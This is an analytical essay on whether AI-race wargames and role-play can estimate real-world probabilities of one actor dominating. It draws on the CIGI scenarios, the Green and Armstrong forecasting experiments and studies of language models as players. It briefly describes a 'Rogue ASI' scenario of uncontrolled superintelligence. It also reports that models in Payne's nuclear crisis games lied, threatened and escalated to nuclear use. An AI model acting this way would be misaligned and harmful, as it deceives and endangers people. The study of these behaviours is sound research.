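On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a full-day workshop on AI and national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios* in 2026.

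They combined five possible rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three numbers of leading actors (many, two or one). They chose five of the 30 combinations for the workshop, mostly extreme ones they thought governments had neglected. Three of the five involve superintelligence.

| Scenario for 2030 | Who holds the most advanced AI | How plausible the organisers think it is |
|---|---|---|
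| AI Stall | Many companies in many countries | Unlikely, given current progress |
| Precarious Precipice | Many companies and states, just short of AGI | No stated likelihood; continues the pace of 2022 to 2026 |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more actors, each with a superintelligence it controls | Control "highly unlikely", at least if superintelligence comes soon |
| Hyperpower | One actor with a superintelligence it controls | The same doubt about control |
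| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody controls | No stated likelihood; they doubt that control methods will be ready in time |

The organisers made these judgements themselves and report no plausibility ratings from the participants. They use a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years to argue that even odds that low would oblige governments to prepare.

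In the Hyperpower scenario, one actor dominates by assumption. Cass-Beggs and da Mota state that an actor with a controllable superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over any actor without one, and that the leader stays ahead by undermining its competitors. They have doubts about whether superintelligence can be controlled, but included the scenario because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. They also write that Hypercompetition could become Hyperpower if one company defeats the others or the companies merge.

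The workshop is most useful for showing what participants thought would happen after one actor had won. Early versions of Intelligence Rising typically stopped when RTAI emerged, but the Ottawa groups started with a winner already in place and asked what it and its rivals would do.

The group that discussed an American superintelligence thought the first and main risk was nuclear confrontation. A rival might strike before the gap in power became too large, or the United States might use its advantage to eliminate its enemies. Participants thought one company's chief executive would probably have ultimate control at the start, and they expected conflict inside the country, from the nationalisation of the company to a military coup. If they were right, some race games that stop with a single winner would have turned into wars, or changed winners, had they continued another turn.

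The group also considered a false agreement, in which the leading country pretends to destroy its superintelligence but secretly carries on. Teams in Intelligence Rising broke treaties in a similar way.

Participants saw Chinese control very differently. Some called it the worst thing that could possibly happen, and the group identified no benefits. Several regarded the United States as an ally of Canada and thought shared values would reduce the risk if a Western democracy gained control first. If players bring such views to a race game, they may work harder to stop a Chinese winner than an American one, and the choice of participants would then make American unipolar endings more common.

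The group also thought China might keep its superintelligence secret until its success in health, technology and trade revealed it. Other countries might notice too late to respond. A game with public announcements each turn could easily leave out this route to dominance.

Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, a government foresight body, led two of the workshop's groups. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) presents four scenarios of its own as tools for questioning assumptions, "not as predictions".

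### A game about animals that became a game about war

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play through the arrival of AGI. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the game, which the organisation adapted from the AI Futures Project's exercise with some early guidance from the project. The game had four rounds and lasted three hours. The roles included governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, their funders and the media. Unlike in the Ottawa workshop, the players decided how the race developed.

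The story begins in January 2029, with China promoting AI-managed chicken farming at home and in Africa. American AI companies achieve AGI after the second round. The United States tightens its controls on chip exports, while China speeds up its production of computing power and makes a deal with the EU for chip components. An agreement to pause AI soon collapses. China stockpiles food to prepare for war, and by the last turn a third world war looks likely.

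A participant noted that both iterations of the animal game ended with the United States and China escalating against each other and animal welfare sidelined. The organisers saw the same pattern "across all runs", but it isn't clear whether that includes the one time they had run the AI Futures Project's exercise without changes.

Both endings are hard to classify. Escalation is not the same as war, and the powers in the Warsaw run were still mobilising when play stopped. That run is probably best classed as multipolar, because China could still prepare for war two rounds after its rival had AGI. The published account doesn't establish whether the United States could have forced China to back down. Even less detail is available about the earlier run.

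No dominant actor appears in either account, but two games are weak evidence that dominance is rare. Even if 70 per cent of such games ended with one dominant actor, there would be a 9 per cent chance that neither of two games did. The two games also had the same organisers and template, so they are weaker evidence than two games from unrelated groups would be.

The players were experts on animals rather than nuclear strategy. Sentient Futures warns that the game was limited by their ability to think like their characters, and says it would make more of the actions about animals if it ran the game again. The arms race still dominated the game, but the template may have contributed a lot to that, since the AI Futures Project built it for simulating a race.

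In one game, vegan employees of a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly, but once the company had AGI, it no longer needed them, and the US government ordered their dismissal. Employees who refuse to cooperate are one of the few checks on a company or state that controls the best AI. A game with teams only for states and companies doesn't represent this check or its loss.

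### What goes unpublished

RAND's three after-action reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and an AI-related biological threat cover 20 sessions. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026) covers 10 of these, with 119 participants. If RAND's total of "hundreds" of simulations means at least 200, the three reports cover at most a tenth of them. This low coverage would matter little if RAND published scenarios in the order it finished analysing them, but if it started with those that had produced the clearest lessons, the published sessions would make officials look more consistent than they are.

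Keeping speakers anonymous harms a count of game outcomes less than keeping the results secret. The Ottawa workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Readers can't tell whether a warning about nuclear war came from an intelligence officer or a software engineer, but they can still see what the groups concluded. When a government classifies a whole exercise, outsiders can't see how it ended and may not know it took place.

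Unpublished games distort estimates most when a game's ending affects whether it is published. A defence ministry might classify a game that its own side won, because the record would show how it won. Organisers who want to warn the public have a reason to write up disasters, and journalists prefer them too. A game that ends in an uneasy balance of power may go unreported because it seems dull.

The table shows how selective publication could affect which of 200 invented games become public. In the middle columns, organisers publish 50 per cent of the disasters, 20 per cent of the games with a dominant actor and 10 per cent of the rest. In the last two columns, governments also classify most of the games with a dominant actor, so only 5 per cent of those become public.

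| Ending | Games played | Published, drama favoured | Share of published | Published, winners also classified | Share of published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant actor | 60 (30%) | 12 | 29% | 3 | 9% |
| Disaster | 40 (20%) | 20 | 48% | 20 | 61% |
| Balance or agreement | 100 (50%) | 10 | 24% | 10 | 30% |

In this example, a preference for publishing dramatic games more than doubles the share of published games that end in disaster but, by chance, barely changes the share that end with one dominant actor. Keeping games with a dominant winner classified then cuts that second share from 29 to 9 per cent. The real publication rates are unknown, so nobody can work out the true shares from the public record.

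The published record also lags behind the games. CIGI published its report the year after the workshop, and the published Robot Insurgency sessions date from spring 2025. Players' expectations about AI may have changed a great deal since then, and games played in late 2026 might not become public until 2027 or later.

Organisers could fix part of this without revealing anything sensitive. Each could list every game it runs, with the date, number of players, stopping rule and type of ending. A defence ministry could release only yearly totals. Sentient Futures has published its starting scenario, role materials and instructions so that other groups can run the game. Those repeat games would be a fair sample only if the groups committed before playing to publish the endings.

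## Whether role-play predicts what real actors do

Even a complete public list of endings would help forecasters only if role-players tend to act as the real states and companies would. Nobody can yet check this for a race to AGI, but forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong checked it for ordinary conflicts. Their results are the best reason to take seriously how often games end in a particular way.

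### The Green and Armstrong experiments

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a real conflict would decide. He chose conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise and disguised most of them. Everyone received the same description and a list of three to six possible decisions, one of which matched what really happened.

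Some students picked the decision they thought most likely. Of the 558 game theorists Green wrote to, 21 did the same, with no time limit. The role-players, who were also mostly students, acted out the conflict. In a dispute over nurses' pay, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each player read one role and the description of the conflict. The group then negotiated until it reached agreement or ran out of time, usually within an hour. The group's decision counted as its forecast. If time ran out, the players recorded what they thought the group would have decided.

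Other researchers suggested that Green's conflicts might not suit game theory. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. He also dropped one of the original six, about a drug company, because nobody had played the consumers on the other side. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

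| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players claim a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers disagree about buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
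| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. But when Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected the forecasts to be, their median answer was higher for game theorists (50 per cent) than for novice role-players (40 per cent).

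Between 10 and 22 groups played each conflict, so Green could also treat the most common decision as a single forecast. That forecast was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the government gave in. Only 4 of 14 groups reached that result, though 9 others came close.

A decision's frequency across runs can be read as a probability only if decisions that occur in 60 per cent of runs turn out to be right about 60 per cent of the time. The eight conflicts allow a rough check. If the share of runs that produced each most common decision were its true probability, those decisions should have been right in about five conflicts. Seven or more would be right by chance about 15 per cent of the time, so the shares may have been accurate or somewhat too low, and there is no sign that they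 were too high.

A frequency can also be useful when the most common result is wrong. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher John Wiley. The two sides cancelled their contract, an outcome given a 12 per cent chance by unaided judgement and 42 per cent by role-play. The most common role-play result was a deal, but the 42 per cent figure was still good reason to prepare for a cancellation. Likewise, if 40 per cent of AI race games ended with one dominant actor, that would be worth knowing even if multipolar endings were more common.

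### Why imagining the other side isn't enough

An easier method would be to ask people to imagine being each party and predict what it would do. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tried this with 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students. Across nine conflicts, the experts were right 31 per cent of the time and the novices 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent expected from guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. In the published version of *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), they describe the gain from imagining as a "small improvement".

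The accuracy of role-play seems to come from the interaction between role-players. A manager at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, gave Green an example. To predict how firms would behave in a new electricity market, the company's executives role-played the managers of the generating companies. They behaved so differently from what they believed sensible that the company ignored the result. The manager later said the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

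Green's role-players were more accurate than the students who gave their opinions, which suggests that role-play can do more than record what players already think. This matters for AI race games because a sceptic could dismiss a tally of endings as a poll of the players' opinions. People who sincerely expect to cooperate may still end up racing once they face a rival in the game. Organisers could test whether playing makes a difference by asking players beforehand how they think the game will end. If the endings closely match those answers, the game probably adds little to a survey.

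The blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) summarises an explanation from Wright, another forecasting researcher. Most people have lived through conflicts, but they may see how that experience applies only once they are caught up in a role. If this is correct, role-play should work less well for situations unlike anything the players have experienced, such as a race to build superintelligence.

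### Objections to the experiments

Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges, but if role-play and game theorists were equally accurate, the chance of role-play coming out ahead in all eight would be 1 in 256. Researchers might also have picked conflicts because their outcomes were surprising, which would put unaided judgement and game theory at a disadvantage. Armstrong and Green both checked for this by comparing easy conflicts with hard ones. In Green's comparison, role-play forecasts had 49 per cent fewer errors than the game theorists' forecasts in the four conflicts the game theorists found easiest, and 45 per cent fewer in the four they found hardest.

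Hindsight is a more serious worry. For six of the eight conflicts, someone wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict was over, and a writer who knows the outcome may hint at it in the list or the description. But the students who used their own judgement worked from the same lists and barely beat chance, so any hints were hard to spot. In the football and nursing disputes, where the lists predated the outcome, role-play was right 60 and 82 per cent of the time, no worse than in the others.

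Some critics said that Green had not really tested game theory, and he accepts that the game theorists seem not to have built formal models. This matters for judging game theory but hardly matters for AI race games, where it is more useful to compare role-play with chance and with ordinary judgement.

Armstrong himself asked whether experimenters who expected role-play to perform best might have influenced the participants. He answered that earlier research had found little evidence that participants try to please experimenters. He also thought the design favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and wanted their method to look good.

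However, Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because he had supplied the role-play results for four of the six conflicts in Green's first study. With a fellow editor's permission, he had also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green answered the reviewers reasonably. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) maintained that none of the criticisms undermined his conclusion and invited supporters of game theory to repeat the work. A replication by people who expected role-play to fail would be more convincing than further results from the same two researchers.

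### From a pay dispute to an AI race

Some features of the experiments carry over well to AI race games. According to Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001), role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change, and the rivalry between the United States and China over AI fits that description. An afternoon of play also seems long enough, since most of Green's groups reached a decision within about an hour.

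Armstrong advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent, but Green found little benefit from careful casting. In the steel company's dispute, he cast eight groups of students by giving the chairman's role to natural leaders and the most technical roles to those who were good with numbers. Five of these groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups cast at random. Students also predicted the outcome of the water conflict between Iraq and Syria in nine runs out of ten, despite having no experience of running a military dictatorship. This suggests that the lack of Chinese players in most AI race games is a smaller problem than it first appears, although one conflict is thin evidence.

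Other features don't carry over. Each of Green's groups had one decision to make, while a race involves a chain of them. Suppose an ending depends on four decisions in a row, and role-play gets each one right 62 per cent of the time. It would then get the whole chain right only 15 per cent of the time. Taking the most common decision from many runs at each stage, with Green's success rate of seven in eight, would raise that to 59 per cent. To do this, organisers would have to stop after each decision, replay it ten times or so, and continue from the most common result. In an ordinary AI race game, everyone continues from whatever one group happened to do. (A wrong step doesn't always matter, since different routes can lead to the same ending.)

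The ending also depends partly on facts that no player decides. A signed agreement would have ended the dispute between the nurses and managers, but in Intelligence Rising a die still determines whether RTAI is safe, even if the players sign a treaty and build it together. Green's results don't cover that die roll. At most, they support using games to predict the human choices in a race, such as whether the runner-up attacks or whether a government takes over its leading company.

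Green also knew that the parties to cast were Iraq, Syria and the Saudi mediator. The designer of an AI race game has to guess which companies and states will matter. If the game leaves out a startup or an army that turns out to be decisive, good role-play can't make up for its absence. There is also no real superintelligence for a player in that role to resemble.

Matching a result to a list of options is also hard. When Green asked five raters to compare the listed decisions with what had happened, most thought no option fully matched in three of the eight conflicts, including the nurses' dispute. Raters would surely disagree more about whether a war-torn world with two half-finished AGIs is multipolar.

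Finally, Green could disguise his conflicts and compare the role-play results with what had happened. In his second study he threw out answers from anyone who correctly identified the conflict. No disguise would work for a race to AGI, and many players have already read about how it might end. There is also no real outcome to compare with yet. A designer could get around both problems by testing the same game rules on a disguised past race. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected its terms. If players usually reached an agreement in the disguised version, that would suggest the rules make treaties too easy.

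### What wargamers say about prediction

The game designer Jim Dunnigan recommended a test of this kind, saying that anyone who wants a wargame to predict the future should make sure it can predict the past. The Dupuy Institute's *Peter Perla on Prediction* (2019) takes the remark from a speech by the wargaming writer Peter Perla.

For much of his career, Perla thought prediction was the wrong aim for wargames. In the early 1990s he told Trevor Dupuy, who believed wargames could be predictive, that nobody could predict the outcome of a Super Bowl, let alone a battle. When Dupuy asked what the point of them was, then, Perla gave what he later called his stock answers, that games develop insights, identify issues and raise questions. Perla told this story in 2017, when he described his younger self as "pretty dogmatic", and Woodford (2018) reproduces it in *Perla On Dupuy*.

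Bookmakers can't say who will win the Super Bowl, but they can give odds, and over many seasons anyone can check whether teams given a 60 per cent chance win about 60 per cent of the time. Perla's remark about the Super Bowl is a good argument against using a game to name the winner of an AI race. It is a weaker argument against using the frequency of outcomes across many games to estimate how likely each one is, although there is no series of past AI races to check those estimates against.

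Perla and McGrady (2011) argue in *Why Wargaming Works* that games are valuable for their effect on the players. A game gives players "synthetic experience", including the stress of making a decision and living with the result, which prepares them for real crises even if those differ from the game in every detail. Perla and McGrady cite the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s as a success, because they helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war. They also mention a 2004 exercise that did not seem to help the American emergency agency respond to Hurricane Katrina. A designer who wants to prepare players has good reason to make disasters more common than they are in reality, because players learn more from a disaster than from an uneventful game. The endings of such a game would be a poor guide to probabilities even if the players behaved exactly like real leaders.

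A working group of experienced wargamers defined validity without reference to prediction (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*). Under their definition, a wargame is valid only if it addresses objectives that suit a game, the players follow the design, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. The group thought these conditions were necessary but not sufficient. A game could meet all of them and still end in a way that would never happen in reality.

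The group was also concerned that games could mislead the people who pay for them, intentionally or not. It borrowed three risk factors from research on scientific fraud: researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects their experiments to be exactly repeatable. The first and third apply to many AI race games, whose organisers often have firm views about how a race would end. Downes-Martin and colleagues point out that these factors don't prove that anything is wrong. The factors do, however, justify the independent review that the group recommends.

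A reader who commented on Woodford's post thought Perla was overcomplicating things, and that a wargame can be a sound experiment if the organisers start with a hypothesis and test it statistically. Green's work partly supports this view. He gave every group the same briefing and recorded one decision from each, and 18 of 22 groups settled the nurses' dispute in the same way. That result measures how people behave under those instructions, even if the real nurses had acted differently, and it became a prediction only when Green compared it with the real settlement.

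Organisers would get the same kind of measurement from alternative conditions games, such as a race played with and without treaty inspectors. A younger Perla could have accepted the result, as long as nobody presented it as the chance that a real treaty would hold.

### Language models as players

Running several dozen games with people takes months at best, while language models can play that many in a day or so. *Shall We Play a Game?*, by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, reviews 100 works on AI in wargames from 2020 to 2025 and finds a sharp shift towards games in which players can propose any move they can put into words. It sorts games by how much freedom the players and the adjudicator have. In chess, neither has any. Intelligence Rising is close to the opposite extreme, where both improvise. Language models have only recently made such games practical to automate, and few researchers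 had tried at the time of the review.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne matched GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival superpowers in a nuclear crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that ran from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

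Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did nothing to stop the models from escalating to nuclear use, though they rarely launched strategic nuclear attacks. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence.

One side won every game, but Payne's rules made that almost certain. If neither side had knocked the other out by the end, the one with the better final balance won. Knockouts are closer to what dominance means in an AI race, and they ended 18 of the 21 games (about 86 per cent). Each game also had only two powers, so the winner had nobody else to overcome.

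The winner depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won every open-ended game against another model but only a third of those with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75 per cent. Against GPT-5.2, Claude won all three open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. If each game were a coin toss, one model would win all three games of one kind and the other all three of the other kind only once in 32 times, so the effect is probably real, though six games are very few. GPT-5.2 could appear passive until it faced defeat by a deadline, then become willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. Players of AI race games usually know roughly when the last turn will come, so a model might behave differently in those games than in one with no announced end.

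### How closely models match people

Payne's tournament had no human players, but he summarises an earlier comparison in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with American MBA students in four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus.

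In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. Gemini and Claude matched the students most often, and Grok least often. In the second round, the range fell to 16 to 33 per cent. Picking at random from the available actions would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so by the second round the models were doing roughly as well as chance.

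It is hard to know how bad this is, because Solopova and colleagues don't report how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. If two groups agreed only half the time, then in the first round the best models would have been as good a stand-in as a second group. The models agreed with the students most in the wildfire scenario, where everyone was responding to the same disaster, and least in the Arctic scenario, where the players were rivals. An AI race involves both rivalry and multiple rounds, the two conditions under which the models resembled people least.

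The two studies also give very different impressions of the models' character. In Payne's games, the models lied, threatened and never backed down. In the simulations by Solopova and colleagues, they emphasized stability and cooperation when explaining their choices, although they chose more severe actions in the second round. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Differences in the roles, the menus of actions and the way to win probably explain more of this contrast than any change in the model.

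### What a thousand runs of one model would measure

Models still have their own habits. Before the nuclear tournament, Payne and a colleague studied nearly 32,000 decisions by models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted flexibly. Payne saw striking parallels in the nuclear games, although those games used models a generation newer.

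When one model plays every team in an AI race game, the American president, the Chinese president and both chief executives all have the same habits. Suppose, for illustration, that a cooperative model keeps its word on a treaty 90 per cent of the time and a more ruthless one does so 40 per cent of the time. A treaty between two copies of the cooperative model would hold in 81 per cent of games, and a treaty between two copies of the ruthless one in 16 per cent. A thousand runs would measure either rate to within about three percentage points. A researcher would therefore report that agreed endings are normal or rare depending on the model, without learning how often Washington and Beijing keep their promises.

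Telling the model to act like a particular leader may not solve this. Payne notes that the models in the study by Lamparth and colleagues couldn't represent meaningful variation in their opponents' characteristics. He used several companies' models in one game, which at least prevents a single set of tendencies from deciding everything. But the models may share tendencies that people lack, since they learned from much of the same text. That text probably includes essays and stories about AI races, so a model might also reproduce an ending from one of them.

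The AI is the one role in which a language model's habits are part of what a researcher would want to measure. A person plays the AI in the AI Futures Project's game, but a language model would resemble the real actor more closely, at least in the early rounds, before the AI in the story becomes far more capable than any current model. A few dozen games with people in the human roles and a model as the AI could therefore be more informative than thousands in which the model plays every role.

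Anyone who publishes endings from races played by AI models should name the model behind each role and state whether the players knew which turn was the last. If a model also judges the moves, its rulings add further variation, as Epstein's comparison of AI judges showed. It would also help to have the same models play Green's eight conflicts first. Students reached the real decision 62 per cent of the time, and if a model scored near 30 per cent, there would be no basis for using it in place of people in a race. A high score would need checking, because the model might have recognised the conflicts despite the disguise, so the best test would use disputes that ended after the model was trained.

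## What a frequency in games says about a real-world probability

A count of endings estimates how often one actor comes to dominate in a particular game, run and played by particular people. This differs from the chance that one actor will dominate the real world, which nobody can find by counting because the first race to RTAI will happen at most once. Even if players always did what their real counterparts would do, the endings could be misleading, because the rules, the starting positions and the facilitator also affect how a game ends.

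The two quantities would be equal if all of the following were true:

1. Organisers published every run, and coders classified the endings correctly.
2. There were enough independent runs to show the game's own rate.
3. The runs began from the positions in which a real race might begin, in the right proportions.
4. Players made the choices that real leaders would make.
5. The rules and the facilitator gave those choices the consequences they would have in reality.

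No organiser has published a full set of coded endings for an AI race game. Green and Armstrong's experiments suggest that role-players often choose as the real parties do, but only for single decisions in ordinary conflicts. Nobody knows whether the consequences in the games are realistic, because no state has had RTAI. A long turn is also enough to make many narrow wins look like ties. The number of runs and the mix of starting positions are easier to fix, and simple arithmetic shows how much they matter.

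### How much 43 games could establish

Suppose that 9 of the 43 recorded games of Intelligence Rising had ended with one dominant actor. This hypothetical figure would be a rate of 21 per cent. If the games were independent, the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion, would run from 11 to 35 per cent. For a share p of n games, with z = 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

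Games with the same facilitator probably aren't independent, because that person makes similar rulings each time. Suppose the endings of two games run by the same facilitator have a correlation of 0.2. With an average rate of 21 per cent, facilitators' long-run rates would have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so one facilitator might see a dominant actor in 5 per cent of games and another in 40 per cent.

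If three facilitators each ran a third of the games, or about 14.3 apiece, the 43 games would carry as much information as

43 ÷ (1 + 13.3 × 0.2) ≈ 12

independent ones. With 12 in place of 43, the interval widens to roughly 7 to 50 per cent. The real groups were unequal and overlapped, so this is only an approximation. It may also be too generous, because the three facilitators regularly exchanged lessons, which would make all 43 games more alike.

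More games run by the same three facilitators would barely help. With a correlation of 0.2 between games run by the same facilitator, their games can never provide more information than 15 independent games (3 ÷ 0.2), even if they run thousands. A fourth facilitator would raise that limit to 20.

### Which races the games represent

A precise rate can still be the wrong one for a forecaster. Suppose that one actor comes to dominate in 10 per cent of games that start even and in 70 per cent of games in which one side starts with a long lead (both figures are hypothetical). If the designers start nine games in ten even, the series as a whole will show

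0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 70 = 16 per cent.

Someone who thinks the two starts are equally likely in reality should put the probability of one dominant actor at 40 per cent. Running a thousand more games with the same mix of starts would only confirm the 16 per cent frequency for that mix.

Readers can make this correction themselves if the organisers report a separate rate for each start, but the result will be imprecise if too few games begin with the rarer one. In a series of 43 games with this mix, only about four would begin with a long lead. If three of those four ended with a dominant actor, the 95 per cent interval for long leads would run from 30 to 95 per cent, and the corrected figure would be almost as uncertain.

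A game's results apply only if the contest it simulates happens. According to War on the Rocks, most American designers who want a war between China and the United States begin with China attacking American forces, because it is hard to start the war the other way round. The results of those games apply only if such an attack occurs. Similarly, an AI race game gives a rate of dominance only for worlds in which powerful AI arrives soon and rivals compete to build it. In a hypothetical example, if there were a 60 per cent chance of such a race, a 40 per cent chance of dominance within it and a 10 per cent chance of dominance otherwise, the overall chance would be 28 per cent. A game could supply only the 40 per cent chance of dominance within the race.

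### The games and the field in late 2026

The right weights depend partly on how close the race is now. Judging by their public models, the leading companies look very close. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first on its index in October 2026 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Three weeks later, it ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google's latest (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The companies' unreleased models may be further apart. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

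Intelligence Rising fits this picture only in part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they first based the leader's advantage on DeepMind, which in 2019 had attracted so many good researchers that others wanted to join them. They acknowledge that the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic has since challenged the idea that the winner takes all, though they still expect power to stay concentrated. The American company teams in their games are giants such as Google and Microsoft, so two of the three companies with the strongest public models in late 2026 have no team of their own.

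The best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones. Each turn in Intelligence Rising covers two years, so the game can easily fail to represent a gap of that size. The AI Futures Project's game removes most of the gap by starting China with a stolen copy of the leading model. A forecaster who expects the gap to last should therefore look for games that start China several months behind and have turns short enough for those months to affect play.

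A lead of several months may also matter more than it used to. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If both sides progress at double the old speed, a six-month gap equals a year of progress at the old speed. Both games include some feedback from AI to AI research. In Intelligence Rising, companies favour projects that increase their research capacity, and in the AI Futures Project's game, AI is already speeding up research when play begins. But the feedback could be stronger or weaker in reality than in the games, and stronger feedback would tend to favour whoever is ahead.

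Washington and Beijing have talked about AI but have announced no binding limit on building it. In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to hold talks, and the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). A game can therefore still realistically start without a treaty, but leaving out any channel between the two governments would make it out of date.

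The public evidence suggests that American companies are starting almost even and that the United States has a modest lead over other countries. Someone who gave long leads a weight of 30 per cent on this basis would get 28 per cent from the hypothetical rates above (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 70). Someone who believes one company is privately holding a much better model could reasonably arrive at a far higher figure.

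### What a result should do to a belief

Forecasters can treat the rate at which games end with one dominant actor as evidence, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright, by asking how likely the same result would have been if the world were different.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the real race will end with one dominant actor and a 70 per cent chance that several will share power, leaving other endings aside. A new series of games then ends mostly in ties. If the rules favour ties, this was likely in either case. Say that it had a 70 per cent chance of happening in a world heading for one winner and an 80 per cent chance in a world heading for several. The result is then 0.875 times as likely in the first world as in the second (70 ÷ 80). Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by this ratio:

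(0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 0.875 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or 27 per cent.

These figures are hypothetical, but they show how little a series of games might justify changing an estimate. If the games followed reality more closely, so that mostly tied endings had only a 30 per cent chance in a world heading for one winner, the same result would lower the estimated probability of one winner from 30 to 14 per cent.

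Ten series with a ratio of 0.875 each would lower the probability to 10 per cent if their errors were independent. If all ten used two-year turns, and the long turns caused the ties, they would provide little more evidence than one series. Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. The designers of AI race games are experts whose beliefs shape the rules, so someone who has already adjusted to their published views shouldn't adjust again because the results of their game match those views.

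An ending is stronger evidence about the real world when the game's rules discourage it. The scoring in Intelligence Rising gives teams little reason to halt development permanently, so if players kept reaching treaties that held, the cause would probably be the players or the situation. Repeated disasters in a game designed to demonstrate disaster should change estimates of the real-world probability very little.

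### A wargame with results for each set of assumptions

The best precedent for an informative series of games comes from military gaming. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe 24 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which they conducted for CSIS, a Washington think tank. They began with a base scenario that set each uncertain factor, such as whether Japan would let American aircraft fly from bases on its territory, to the value they judged most likely. In later runs they changed some of these assumptions to see whether the result changed.

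| Assumptions | Runs | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Base scenario | 3 | Two quick Chinese defeats; one stalemate going against China |
| Pessimistic for Taiwan and its allies | 18 or 19 | Three clear Chinese defeats; the rest stalemates |
| Optimistic for Taiwan and its allies | 2 | Two quick Chinese defeats |
| Taiwan fights alone | 1 | Chinese victory after ten weeks |
| "Ragnarok": Japan stays neutral and American bombers are ineffective | At least 1 | Chinese victory |

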